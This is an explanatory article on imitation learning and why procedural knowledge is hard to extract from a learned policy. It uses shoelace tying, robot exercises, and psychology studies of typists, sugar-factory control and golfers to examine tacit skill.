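# Learning from demonstrations and the difficulty of extracting procedural knowledge from a learned policy

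## What are procedural knowledge, a policy and learning from demonstrations?

Procedural knowledge is knowing how to do something, such as tie a shoelace, ride a bicycle or land an aircraft, and people show that they have it by doing the task. Declarative knowledge is knowing facts that one can state, such as that aircraft normally land into the wind. Someone can have a lot of procedural knowledge about an activity but very little declarative knowledge about it. This makes the activity harder to automate, because the usual way to program a machine is to write the procedure down.

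Learning from demonstrations, also called imitation learning, produces a program without anyone writing it by hand. A skilled person does the task while sensors record the situation and the person's movements, and an algorithm then fits a program to the recordings. The program is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) described an early example, ALVINN, which learned to steer a converted van from a human driver's demonstration in under five minutes. Much larger networks now learn to move robot arms in a similar way. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method's appeal with the grip on a wet cup, where the right firmness is hard to specify but easy to demonstrate.

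Training produces a working controller but no description of how it works, so its builders still cannot write down the skill. Extraction is the attempt to produce an explicit, human-readable procedure from the trained controller.

### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the distinction famous. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent may learn them all by heart and still play badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and cannot apply it. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is not a matter of knowing more facts.

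Philosophers still dispute whether knowing how is distinct from knowing that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes intellectualism, the view that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, though the knower may grasp the relevant proposition in a practical way and be unable to put it into words. Psychologists draw a related distinction between procedural and declarative memory systems, and their standard evidence is the patient H.M. After brain surgery he could form no new memories of facts or events, yet over ten trials he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. He needed someone to explain the task again at the start of each trial, so his performance also relied on some declarative knowledge. The philosophical dispute matters little for extracting procedural knowledge from a policy, because both sides can accept that a person may do something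 well and be unable to explain how.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, put that inability at the centre of his work. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) pointed out that a cyclist may ride perfectly well with no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of how he keeps his balance. His best-known line, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from *The Tacit Dimension* (2009), a reissue of a 1966 book. Knowledge that a person uses but does not, or cannot, put into words is usually called tacit knowledge.

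### States, actions, demonstrations and policies

Four terms from machine learning are needed, and a car on a straight road is enough to explain them. The state is the situation at one moment. For this car there are three: left of the lane's centre, centred, or right of it. An action is what the driver does next, and there are three of those as well: steer left, hold the wheel, or steer right. A demonstration is a recording of an expert doing the task, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, treat as a set of pairs, each holding a state and the action the expert took in it. If the recorder stores ten pairs a second, two seconds of driving might give these twenty:

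| State | Steer left | Hold | Steer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of centre | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Centred | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Right of centre | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A policy maps what a system observes to what it does next. It can name one action for each state or give each action a probability. The definition doesn't specify what a policy is made of. Three lines of if-then rules could drive this car, and so could a network with a million adjustable numbers. The two might behave identically, but a reader could learn much more from the rules.

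The same definitions apply to a real robot, whose state contains much more information. It includes millions of pixel values from the robot's cameras and the angles of its joints. The robot's actions are continuous movements instead of a choice among three.

### What behavioural cloning optimises

Behavioural cloning is the plainest form of learning from demonstrations. It treats the recorded pairs as an ordinary supervised learning problem, with the state as the question and the expert's action as the right answer. Write θ for the adjustable numbers in the network, and π_θ(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. Training looks for the θ that makes this sum, taken over all N recorded pairs, as large as possible:

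Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ),  i = 1, …, N

The policy scores well when it gives high probability to the expert's actions. The logarithm heavily penalizes the policy for giving almost no probability to an action the expert took.

In the bottom row of the table, the driver steered left three times and held the wheel once. If the policy steers left with probability p and otherwise holds, that row contributes 3 log p + log(1 − p). This is largest at p = 3/4, where it is about −2.25 using natural logarithms. A policy that steers left 99 per cent of the time, which most people would call better driving, scores −4.64. The highest-scoring clone therefore reproduces the driver's frequencies, including holding the wheel one time in four.

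The driver may have done nothing because he was looking in the mirror, or because he knew that the slope of the road would bring the car back by itself. The sum is the same in both cases. It has no term for staying on the road or for the driver's reasons, and it contains no name for a step such as "correct the drift".

Researchers can add some of this information separately. Many robot policies take a written instruction as an extra input. Vision-language-action models, for example, are networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. The instruction specifies the task but usually not how to do it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe a method that goes further by training the network to predict phrases such as "move to the door" alongside the actions, but people had to supply those phrases with the demonstrations, and the finished policy no longer produces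 them. Another family of methods, inverse reinforcement learning, is used to infer a reward function that explains the expert's behavior. This function is a numerical score of how desirable each outcome is. It suggests what the goal might be but doesn't specify the procedure for reaching it.

The form of the objective also affects what the policy learns. A simple version for continuous actions has the policy output one movement and penalises its squared distance from the expert's. If experts pick up a cup sometimes by the handle and sometimes by the rim, the movement that minimises the average penalty lies between the two, where there may be nothing to hold. Such an in-between movement is part of the policy even though no expert made it or would have recommended it. Gao and colleagues cite an insertion task with a tolerance of one millimetre on which the squared-distance version succeeded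 6.7 per cent of the time, against 83.3 per cent for a version that can represent several distinct answers.

### Why small copying errors grow

Supervised learning assumes that the test inputs come from the same source as the training inputs. A policy breaks this assumption as soon as it starts acting, because its actions affect which states come next. Suppose the human driver never strayed more than 30 centimetres from the centre of the lane, but the clone steers slightly wrong and ends up 60 centimetres out. No recorded pair covers that position, so the clone's next action may also be wrong and take it further out.

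*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound. If a policy errs with probability ε on the states the expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps. This is because the first mistake can come at any of the T steps, with probability about ε each time, and in the worst case it leads to a mistake at every later step, up to T more. For a minute of driving at ten decisions a second, T is 600. If ε is one in a thousand, isolated errors would average 0.6 mistakes, while the bound allows 360. The bound is a worst case, and a policy would make far fewer mistakes on a road where small errors are easy to undo.

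Errors can grow faster when actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for some smooth and apparently harmless control problems, the error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert is simple and stable. A low copying error on recorded data is therefore weak evidence that a policy works, and Gao and colleagues recommend also running the policy through the full task.

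The remedy is to include recoveries in the training data. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, does this in rounds. In each round, the current policy chooses the actions, the expert labels each state it reaches with the action he would have taken there, and the policy is retrained on all the data collected so far. The upper bound on the number of mistakes then grows in proportion to T instead of T², provided that the expert could recover quickly from any single wrong action. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that these repeated rounds are not always necessary. Adding random noise to the expert's movements during recording pushes him slightly off course, so the data includes his corrections. On physical robots, *Recova* (2026) reports that DAgger training raised mean success from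 23.8 to 77.5 per cent, and that adding separate recovery skills raised it to 87.5 per cent.

A good policy includes how to recover from mishaps, but smooth expert performance doesn't show this. What can be extracted about recovery therefore depends on which mishaps happened to occur during recording.

### The expert, the record and the policy

The practical importance of compounding error is less settled than the theory suggests. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, using a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a table leg and screws it into a table top. With only 100 demonstrations, compounding error had a large effect on how often the robot needed to look again and re-decide. With 200 or more, it mattered more that the expert was using information the policy never received.

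To isolate this, they wrote two artificial experts. One chose its actions using only the current and previous moment, which was also all the policy could see. The other also had some human habits, such as pausing for a hidden number of steps or lining up the table leg several times before inserting it. Policies that copied the second expert and re-decided at short intervals often hovered over the leg, lining up repeatedly without moving on to the next step. Two frames of video do not show how long a pause has lasted. Three rounds of extra corrections did not stop the hovering, because the corrections contained the same hidden counting. Longer histories helped, and with enough data the policies given 12 to 20 frames did best. These results come from one simulated task, though the pattern with longer histories also appeared in three other simulated tasks and two on real robots.

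Discussions of machine skill often confuse the expert's knowledge, the demonstrations and what the policy learned. In that experiment, the expert's knowledge included a count of how many alignments were left. The demonstrations contained images and movements but no count. The policy learned that lining up and picking up are both plausible near the leg.

The expert's knowledge, the recorded demonstrations and the learned policy can all differ. A human expert has reasons and memories that no sensor captures. The recording contains details the expert could not report, such as the exact timing of his hand movements, and it also includes his mistakes. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that some recorded states exist only because the demonstration was imperfect. A policy can also fit the recording closely while relying on something that accompanied the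 expert's action but did not cause it, an error known as causal confusion. Interviewing the expert may therefore suggest what to look for in the policy, but it cannot establish what the policy does.

### Four tests of an extracted procedure

Suppose someone tries to extract a procedure from the cloned car's policy and proposes this: if the car is right of centre, steer left; if it is left of centre, steer right; otherwise, hold the wheel steady. The success of such a proposal can be judged by four tests.

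1. A person can follow it. A reader can go from a situation to an action and predict what comes next. The three-part rule passes easily, and a printout of a million network weights does not.
2. It can be executed. A machine can run it without a skilled person filling the gaps. "Keep to the middle" fails. Polanyi made the same point about teaching: in so far as a lesson depends on the pupil's own intelligent effort, the teacher has not defined what the pupil must do.
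3. It has fidelity to the policy, meaning that it matches what the policy really does. The proposed rule always corrects when the car is off centre, whereas the clone corrects three times in four. Across the twenty recorded states the two agree 90 per cent of the time on average.
4. It holds in situations outside the training data. On a bend, or two metres from the centre, the procedure still gives the action the policy would take, even if that action puts the car in a ditch.

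Fidelity is easy to confuse with quality. The proposed rule probably drives better than the clone, which makes it a less accurate description of the clone. The 90 per cent agreement also depends on which states are averaged. If the clone spends most of its time off centre, agreement falls towards 75 per cent even though neither the rule nor the policy has changed.

Some of the tests are easy to pass. An exact copy of the network passes the last three perfectly but doesn't help anyone understand how the network works. Ryle's chess maxims have the opposite problem, because a weak player can understand and recite them all and still not be able to work out from them which piece to move.

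## Why is tying a shoelace hard to write down?

Tying a shoelace looks much easier to put into words than playing chess well. It takes a few seconds, most adults do it without thinking, and parents teach it to small children. An ordinary written instruction for a bow might run like this:

1. Hold one end of the lace in each hand.
2. Cross the right end over the left.
3. Tuck it under the left end and up through the gap.
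4. Pull both ends tight.
5. Fold each end into a loop.
6. Cross one loop over the other.
7. Tuck the top loop under the other and through the gap.
8. Pull both loops tight.

Written instructions for tying a shoelace will probably seem complete to anyone who can already tie a bow, even when they leave out much of the detail needed by a beginner or by a programmer controlling a robot hand.

| Step | Missing grip or tension | Missing sign of success | Missing repair |
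|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How far from the tip to hold | Both ends are long enough to fold | If one end is short, work the lace back through the eyelets |
| 2–3 | Which fingers pin the crossing while one hand lets go | The ends come out on opposite sides | If the end falls back out of the gap, cross again |
| 4 | Enough pull to close the shoe without hurting the foot | The half-knot stays shut when the pull stops | If it springs open, pull harder or press a finger on it |
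| 5 | A pinch at the base of each loop, firm enough to stop it unfolding | Each loop stands up with a free end hanging beside it | If a loop slips, fold it again and check step 4 |
| 6–7 | How far to relax one pinch so that the loop can pass | One loop shows on each side | If the free end comes through as well, pull it back |
| 8 | Pull on the loops and leave the free ends alone | The bow survives a light tug | If a loop shrinks to nothing, return to step 5 |

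The list also omits that friction alone has to keep the first half-knot shut between steps 4 and 5, when the hands stop pulling so that they can form the loops. This is easy to forget when writing down the actions because nothing seems to happen at that moment.

The writer could expand step 4 to say, "Pull the ends apart with equal force until the crossing rests on the tongue of the shoe, then ease off. If the crossing opens, pull harder and try again. If it opens a second time, press a finger on it while making the loops. If the foot hurts, start again with less force." This helps, but it still doesn't specify how hard to pull, because that depends on how slippery the lace is and how the shoe fits. The reader also has to judge by sight or touch whether the crossing has opened. The expanded step is now a small policy, since it gives different actions for different situations instead of a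 list of actions in order.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a comic example of this kind of expansion in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968). He imagined a little man in the head who fetches a book called *Tying One's Shoes* and pushes a labelled button for each instruction. Because taking hold of a lace is itself complicated, Fodor added a foreman to supervise it, with workers under him who search for the lace and bend the fingers. Fodor still thought that the instructions explained how we tie our shoes, and that the little man stood in for mechanisms psychologists could not yet describe. The eight steps above fit that view quite well, since they give the right order of events but leave nearly all the seeing and gripping to the little man.

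### Reef bows and granny bows

Some omissions are easy to fix once somebody notices them. Step 6 contains one that many lifelong tiers have never noticed.

A bow is two half-knots, the second tied on top of the first with loops instead of single ends. In step 2, the right end crosses over the left. If the left loop crosses over the right in step 6, the second half-knot mirrors the first and makes a reef bow, which has a reef knot (also called a square knot) at its core. Crossing the right loop over the left again makes a granny bow, which holds much less well. A reader following the instruction "Cross one loop over the other" could tie either bow.

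CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, explains on its website for children how to tell a reef bow from a granny bow. The loops of a reef bow point straight out to the sides of the shoe, while those of a granny bow sit at a slant. Reversing the first crossing corrects a granny bow, and the more complicated second half stays the same. CSIRO says a surprising number of people tie the granny bow, though it gives no figure. They may have tied their laces every day for decades, and taught children to tie them the same way, without knowing that there are two knots.

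Looking closely at the knot doesn't help much either. In *Tangled Physics*, Croom and Firestone (2024) showed 49 people pairs of photographs of four simple knots, including the reef and the granny, and asked which knot in each pair would hold better. They chose the stronger one 42.1 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, and nobody ranked all four correctly. A second group, who could turn the knots around in a video, scored 49.6 per cent. A third, who saw diagrams of the strands beside the photographs, scored 36.9 per cent. Yet people could see how the strands ran. Another group correctly matched photographs to diagrams 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

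These knots joined two pieces of thread and were simpler than a bow, and the viewers could not pull on them. Pulling makes the difference obvious, as the mathematician Vishal Patil told New Hampshire Public Radio (2020), because a reef knot in a shoelace tends to hold and a granny knot tends to slip. The experiments still suggest that adding a good picture would not complete the instruction, since a reader can copy a diagram exactly without knowing whether the knot will hold.

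### Why laces come undone

People who tie their shoes don't need to know why one bow holds better than another, and until recently nobody could have explained it in much detail. Daily-Diamond, Gregg and O'Reilly (2017) filmed a runner on a treadmill at 900 frames per second for *The roles of impact and inertia in the failure of a shoelace*. Her granny bow barely changed for many strides, then came undone within one or two. When she tied a reef bow about equally tight, it did not come undone during the test.

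They traced the failure to two effects. Each time the shoe hits the ground, the impact deforms the middle of the knot and loosens it. The swinging leg then whips the free ends about, and their inertia pulls a little lace through the loosened middle. As a free end gets longer it pulls harder, and as the loop shrinks it resists less, so the lace slips faster until the loop is gone. Neither effect was enough alone. A lace that often came undone within fifty feet of walking stayed tied when the wearer only stamped on the spot or only swung the leg from a table.

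To compare the knots under controlled conditions, the researchers mounted them on a pendulum that struck a surface at about seven times the acceleration of gravity, roughly what they had measured in walking. With three-gram weights on the free ends, 8 of 15 reef bows failed within fifteen minutes, and every granny bow failed. Those weights were 22 times as heavy as the free end, and reef bows hit from the same direction never failed with lighter weights or none. The comparison between the knots is therefore more informative than the failure rates.

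Daily-Diamond and colleagues suspected that twist explained the difference but could not prove it. Three years later, Patil, Jörn Dunkel and two colleagues at MIT published a model that supports this explanation. MIT's *How strong is your knot?* explains that a knot's strength depends partly on the direction in which each segment of rope twists as the knot tightens. If many segments twist the same way, the whole knot can roll open, according to gCaptain's *How strong is your favorite knot?* (2020), a report on the same work. The twist changes direction more often in the reef than in the granny, and the opposing twists help to lock the reef. *Twist deformation of physical trefoil knots* (2025) also found, in experiments and simulations, that a simple knot under increasing twist can suddenly change shape as energy stored in the twist turns into bending.

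Sailors and scouts preferred the reef knot long before any of this work. A reader who knows no mechanics can follow their preference if step 6 includes "the left loop over the right", but no comparable phrase would specify the tension in step 4.

A camera records which loop went on top even if the person tying the shoelace has never thought about it. A policy that copied recordings of granny bows would presumably tie granny bows too, and the people in the recordings could not have warned its builders.

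### Exercises with blocks, boxes and laces

AI teachers use exercises of this kind to show students how much an easy task involves. Michael Genesereth and Nils Nilsson devised one in which four people act as a single robot and build an arch from three blocks. According to the rules on aimacode, a site of exercises for an AI textbook, one person plays the brain. Only the brain knows the goal, but the brain cannot see the blocks. Another person plays the eyes, describing the scene and answering questions. The other two play the hands. Each wears a blindfold and an oven mitt and obeys only simple movement commands, such as "move two inches forward." The brain may not tell them to pick something up.

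Swarthmore College's *The Robot Exercise* describes a version in which students must stack two boxes, each too big for one hand. This usually takes them 30 to 60 minutes. Attempts can fail because both hands touch the box but not on opposite sides, or because the top box arrives over the bottom one with its centre of mass in the wrong place. The student playing the brain soon learns to check the result of every move and replan. He also often starts using his own hands to show what he means, though the blindfolded participants can't see them.

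IIT Kanpur's *Homework 2* (2011), an assignment for a cognitive science course in India, required each group of students to get a "robot" to perform a familiar task expertly. One member played the robot and followed written directions without thinking about the goal. One of the six groups had to get the robot to tie a shoe, while the others had tasks such as opening a lock or brushing teeth.

The assignment asked students whether the expert could describe exactly what he was doing. It also asked them to compare two accounts of the skill. A symbolic account uses explicit rules about named things, such as loops and crossings. In a connectionist account, a neural network stores the skill in its adjustable numbers.

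One of the shoe group's reports, IIT Kanpur's *To get a ROBOT tie your Shoelace*, begins with ten basic commands, including moving the hand to coordinates (X, Y, Z) and pulling the string "to a given tension T". The students had no value for T. They also couldn't specify where to hold a loop, because the best place depends on the length of the lace. Their solution was to let the robot learn this by tying laces of different lengths, holding them at different points, and keeping whatever worked best. The report also covers other things that vary, including poor light, a shoe at an odd angle, a moving bus and a half-tied knot.

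*Getting a robot to tie a shoe*, an overview by a student group at IIT Kanpur, calls what goes on in the mind of someone tying a shoe "extremely difficult to express" in ordinary language. It also gives a rough coursework estimate that the raw task has a million dimensions, so a full description of the movements would need about a million numbers, or 10,000 for each of the 100 time steps the assignment suggested. Grouping movements into functions, such as one for making a loop, greatly reduces the count. The students had found for themselves that a short description depends on having terms for skills that somebody has already encoded.

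Fodor's paper shows that philosophers were using the shoelace example by 1968, but he used his little man to argue about the mind, not as a classroom exercise. No classroom use earlier than the Kanpur course has been found, and the example has no traceable first source in AI teaching. The course also had students consider picking up a pencil, in IIT Kanpur's *Homework 4* (2013).

### A machine that ties laces by fixed steps

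A complete written procedure for tying a shoelace exists, and five engineering students at the University of California, Davis, built a machine that follows one. They were limited to two motors and 600 dollars (Choi, Thai and colleagues, 2018, *Shoe Tying Robot*). One motor slides a gear to whichever mechanism should move next, and the other supplies the power. *Robot Ties Your Shoes for Only $600!* describes how the shoe sits on a pedestal inside a wooden frame while a pair of mirrored hooks lifts the laces, twists them when needed and pulls them back and forth into a bow. The process takes about four minutes.

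The students could write the steps down because their hardware settles most of the questions in the table above. The pedestal fixes the position of the shoe, so the program does not have to find it. The hooks replace ten fingers that could grip anywhere, and the gears limit how the hooks can move. Each step therefore starts from nearly the same state every time, so a list with one action per step is enough. If someone turned the shoe sideways or fitted a lace half as long, the list would probably fail, because a fixed sequence cannot respond to the change.

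Daily-Diamond and colleagues used the same method when they needed identical knots for their pendulum. They hung weights from the loops to set the tension, because asking people to pull the knots tight would not have made them identical. A template set the loops and free ends at 8.26 centimetres. They had found a value for T, but it applied only to their laces on their apparatus.

So explicit steps are enough when the situation hardly varies, or when someone can build equipment that keeps it from varying. Some of the skill goes into designing that equipment. The Davis students had to work out a path for a hook that no later step would need to correct, and the finished machine repeats that path without anyone having to judge it again.

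We also learn very little from the machine's procedure about how people tie laces. Devin Balkcom, whose laboratory at Dartmouth College works on knot-tying machines, wants to analyze the task in terms of the string. In an interview with Cole, in *Devin Balkcom on Robots and the Mechanics of Motion*, he asked what is the simplest set of actions that can tie a complicated knot. The motions of two hooks and some gears are a reasonable answer for a bow, but no human hand moves that way.

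An explicit procedure can also be wrong. A reader of Hackaday, an engineering blog that featured the machine, commented that the machine ties a granny bow because both passes go the same way. The comment is unconfirmed, but if it is right, the program runs exactly as written and makes the weaker knot every time.

### Completing instructions with a language model

Most written instructions have to work without special equipment, so another approach is to add what the writer left out. Lamazzi, Gangemi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Tacit Knowledge Extraction via Logic Augmented Generation and Active Inference*, using large language models and three videos on how to replace a phone battery, a phone display and the speaker of a handheld games console.

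The method has two stages. In the first, the model turns a video or its transcript into a structured list of steps, tools and parts, limited to a fixed vocabulary and to what the source contains. In the second, the model uses the transcript to infer what else must be present for each action to be physically possible. It records a justification and a confidence score for each addition, and keeps the additions separate from the source's content.

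In one transcript, the technician says to lay a bracket back over some connectors. He mentions no tool, so the first stage lists none. The second stage adds tweezers because people usually handle small brackets and screws with them, and the video shows the technician using them. In another case, the model added that the bracket's screw holes should line up with the threaded posts on the frame, which is a way to tell that the step succeeded. None of the steps for tying the bow include this kind of detail.

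To score the results, experts listed the tools and parts in more than 90 operations. In the first stage, which used transcripts, the models found between 57 and 81 per cent of the listed tools. After the second stage, every model found more than 91 per cent, and none added a tool that the experts had not listed. Lamazzi and colleagues have not yet tested whether the completed instructions help people carry out repairs better.

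The scores also cover only things with names. The paper counts force, timing and alignment as tacit knowledge but did not measure how well the models supplied them. For the bow, a language model could probably add the missing direction in step 6 and a warning about uneven ends, since many people have written about both. For step 4, it might add "firmly, but not so tightly that it hurts". A human writer would probably add something similar, and the reader would still have to learn by trying how hard to pull.

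### Moravec's paradox

Tying a shoelace fits a pattern now called Moravec's paradox. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that humans sense and move mostly without conscious thought because their brains contain the results of a billion years of evolution in those skills. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he thought people find it hard because it is so new.

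Arvind Narayanan challenged Moravec's paradox in a January 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology, *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Plenty of tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses or judging how bright an image is. Others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. AI researchers find neither kind interesting and rarely discuss them. The remaining tasks are easy for one side and hard for the other, so the selection itself produces the pattern.

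The same objection applies to the shoelace. Teachers choose this example because people find tying a shoelace easy and programmers find it hard to program, so it cannot be evidence that tasks people find easy are usually hard to program.

One reader of AI as Normal Technology defended a narrower version of the paradox. He argued that the real contrast is between formal and physical worlds, since a chess position fits into 32 bytes while no practical amount of data fully describes a flower. This version holds up better against Narayanan's point about sampling because its reasoning does not depend on which tasks researchers like. It also explains the two-motor machine, whose pedestal and hooks make a shoe a little more like a chessboard, with few positions and few possible moves.

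Even so, a task that is hard to describe may not stay hard for machines. Narayanan's example is computer vision, which people cited in support of the paradox until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012 and 2013. Researchers achieved this by training networks on examples, not by writing down how people recognise things. Robots have since learned to tie shoelaces from human demonstrations, without anyone specifying a value for T.

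## Why can skilled people often not say what they do?

Someone who has tied their shoes every day for decades may still be unable to say which loop goes on top. Psychologists usually explain this as an effect of practice. Beginners recall the steps and follow them. With practice, they come to react directly to the situation without recalling any steps, so they have little to report.

There is good evidence that people leave out much of what they do when they describe a skill. The evidence that they could not have described the missing parts is weaker, because some of them did much better when asked a different question.

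### How practice turns steps into routines

The psychologist Paul Fitts divided skill learning into three stages, which he later developed with Michael Posner. In the cognitive stage, learners work from instructions and often repeat them to themselves. In the associative stage, they gradually stop making mistakes and talking themselves through the task. In the autonomous stage, they keep improving, often indefinitely. These stages don't explain how the changes happen. Anderson (1981), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, proposed a mechanism detailed enough to simulate on a computer.

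Anderson's model keeps facts separate from productions, which are rules of the form "IF this is the situation, THEN do that". He wrote twelve productions for adding numbers in columns. For a column containing 4, 8 and 3, one production sets a running total to zero. Others add the digits in turn, giving 4, 12 and 15, and another writes down the 5 and carries the 1.

Someone learning a new skill has no productions for it yet, only facts from the instructions and some general productions for following any instructions. Anderson called the change from this state to a skilled one "knowledge compilation" and divided it into two processes. Tying the first half-knot of a bow can illustrate both, although much of Anderson's own evidence came from students learning geometry proofs.

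- Before compilation, the learner remembers that he should tuck the top end under after crossing the ends. He also has a general rule: IF one step is finished and memory supplies another, THEN do that one. He has to recall the fact every time.
- Proceduralization builds the fact into the rule: IF the ends are crossed, THEN tuck the top one under.
- Composition merges rules that always follow each other: IF there is an end in each hand, THEN cross them and tuck.

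The last rule is faster because it involves no recall. This also explains why beginners stop talking to themselves. They were repeating the instructions to keep them in working memory, which holds the few things a person has in mind at any moment, and the last rule works without the instructions.

Practice keeps changing the rules after compilation. It can widen a rule to cover more situations, narrow it to exclude some, or strengthen it after success. When two rules fit, the more specific one takes precedence, so the rule that produces "men" overrides the general rule of adding an "s" to form a plural. A skilled person could therefore acquire many exceptions that were never in the instructions.

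On this account, the learner may still remember the original fact, but forgetting it would not make him any worse at the task. An expert who remembers his first lesson may mislead people by repeating it, because his rules may have changed a good deal since then.

### Skills that nobody put into words

Compilation starts from instructions, but people learn some skills without any. *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) describes language as the standard example. Most people other than linguists cannot state the grammatical rules their speech appears to follow, and they did not learn to speak by memorizing those rules.

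Typing may be another example. In *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard*, Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013) tested whether typists know where the letters are. According to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to 'let your fingers do the walking'* (2013), the 100 participants typed 72 words per minute on average and hit the correct key 94 per cent of the time. When they then had 80 seconds to write the letters on a picture of a blank keyboard, they put an average of only 15 of the 26 in the right place.

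The typists might have memorized the layout as beginners and since forgotten it, as the compilation theory would suggest. To check this, the researchers had 24 skilled typists learn the Dvorak keyboard, which has the letters in different places. Once reasonably proficient, they could place only 17 letters on a blank Dvorak keyboard. Gordon Logan, who supervised the research, concluded that typists never consciously learn the positions. The evidence is indirect, since the typists could have learned some positions and forgotten them before the test. However, they had much less time to forget than people who had used an ordinary keyboard for years.

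The same skill can also start from explicit instructions. Logan remembered that one of the first assignments in a typing class he took as a boy was to memorize the keyboard.

The typists' scores also depended on how the researchers asked. When Snyder and colleagues asked for one key at a time, accuracy rose from 57 to 79 per cent, still well below the typists' accuracy when typing. In *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010), typists had to judge the direction from one letter to another on the keyboard. Those who only imagined the keyboard were slower and less accurate than those who could look at it or who typed the two letters before answering. Typing the letters apparently let people find out where their fingers went. Experts can answer questions about their skill in the same way, but they are then partly observing themselves as a bystander would.

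### Running a sugar factory

The typists knew something that they could not easily state. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, tested whether people could get better at a task without getting better at answering questions about it. One of their tasks was to run a simulated sugar factory. On each turn, the participant chose how many workers to employ, and the computer showed how much sugar they produced. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the equation:

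Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁

Here Wₜ is the number of workers this turn in hundreds, Pₜ is this turn's output in thousands of tons, and Pₜ₋₁ is the previous turn's output. Wₜ and Pₜ can range only from 1 to 12. On about two-thirds of turns, the computer also randomly shifted the output up or down by 1,000 tons. The target was 9,000 tons, and anything from 8,000 to 10,000 counted as a success.

The factory is hard to control because high output on one turn reduces output on the next. Suppose it has just produced 6,000 tons. Employing 900 workers raises output to 12,000 tons, but keeping them for another turn brings it back to 6,000. The same workforce would hold output steady if the factory had started at 9,000. Someone looking for a fixed relationship between the number of workers and sugar output will therefore not find one.

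Practice made people significantly better at controlling the systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Explaining how the systems worked helped people answer more questions correctly but did not improve their control unless they also talked aloud while working. Talking aloud without the explanation made no difference. A stated rule can therefore improve performance, but people may have to keep using it as they act.

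Berry and Broadbent also found that people who controlled the systems better tended to answer fewer questions correctly. Some psychologists took this to mean that people have two learning systems, one verbal and one not, which can interfere with each other.

Buchner and colleagues had a simpler explanation. The factory has twelve possible outputs and twelve possible workforces, which makes 144 combinations. A good controller soon gets close to 9,000 tons and stays there, so he sees few of the combinations. A bad controller varies the output more and sees what happens in more of them. The questions covered the whole range, including many combinations that a good controller had never encountered.

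They tested this with 38 students, who met about 20 different combinations on average in each block of 30 turns. Over two experiments, students with better control met fewer combinations, and students who met more combinations answered more questions correctly, as expected, but both patterns appeared only under certain conditions. So a student with good control might do badly on the questions because he had met few combinations, rather than because he had knowledge he couldn't express.

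### Whether the questions were the right ones

Shanks and St. John made a more general objection to experiments of this kind. They proposed two conditions that a test must meet before a psychologist can conclude that people learned something unconsciously. Under the Information Criterion, the test must cover the information that people actually use, which may not be what the experimenter had in mind. Under the Sensitivity Criterion, the test must be able to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge.

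Experiments from the 1950s show why the first condition matters. Experimenters asked people to say any words they liked and murmured "umhmm" after every plural noun. People began saying more plural nouns but could not state the rule. In 1961, the psychologist Don Dulany showed that they were knowingly following a different rule, which was to stay with the same kind of thing. Someone who got an "umhmm" for "emeralds" would go on to "rubies", which is also plural. The learning had seemed unconscious because the experimenters were looking for the plural-noun rule.

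The sugar factory questions may similarly have missed what people knew. A participant could have learned that adding a few workers helps when output is low, without knowing enough to predict the exact output in an unfamiliar situation. According to Shanks and St. John, *Verbalizable knowledge and skilled task performance* (Sanderson, 1989) found that people often begin with wrong beliefs about how a system works and may revise them many times before their answers become more accurate, so a questionnaire that counts only correct answers will show no change during this period. With prolonged practice, people's answers did begin to improve along with their performance.

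Shanks and St. John denied that people's poor descriptions of what they have learned are good evidence of unconscious learning, but they did not deny that the descriptions are often poor. Even if an expert learned a skill consciously, anyone trying to write it down still has a problem if the expert cannot describe it when asked. Their argument does suggest that it is better to put the expert back in the situation and ask about something specific than to ask for the rules in general.

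### Golfers' memories of a putt

The psychologists Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr (2001) asked novice and expert golfers to write a description of the last in a series of putts, with enough detail for a friend to make the same putt. Novices reported about two more mechanical steps than experts did, such as how they positioned their hands or swung the putter. This fits the idea that experts no longer attend to these steps and so do not remember them.

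In a follow-up, *Expertise, attention, and memory in sensorimotor skill execution*, experienced golfers used a "funny putter" that disrupted their usual technique, and they then gave extensive descriptions of their putts. This suggests that experts can still notice the mechanics when their usual routine doesn't work, so an unfamiliar tool might help them describe what they do.

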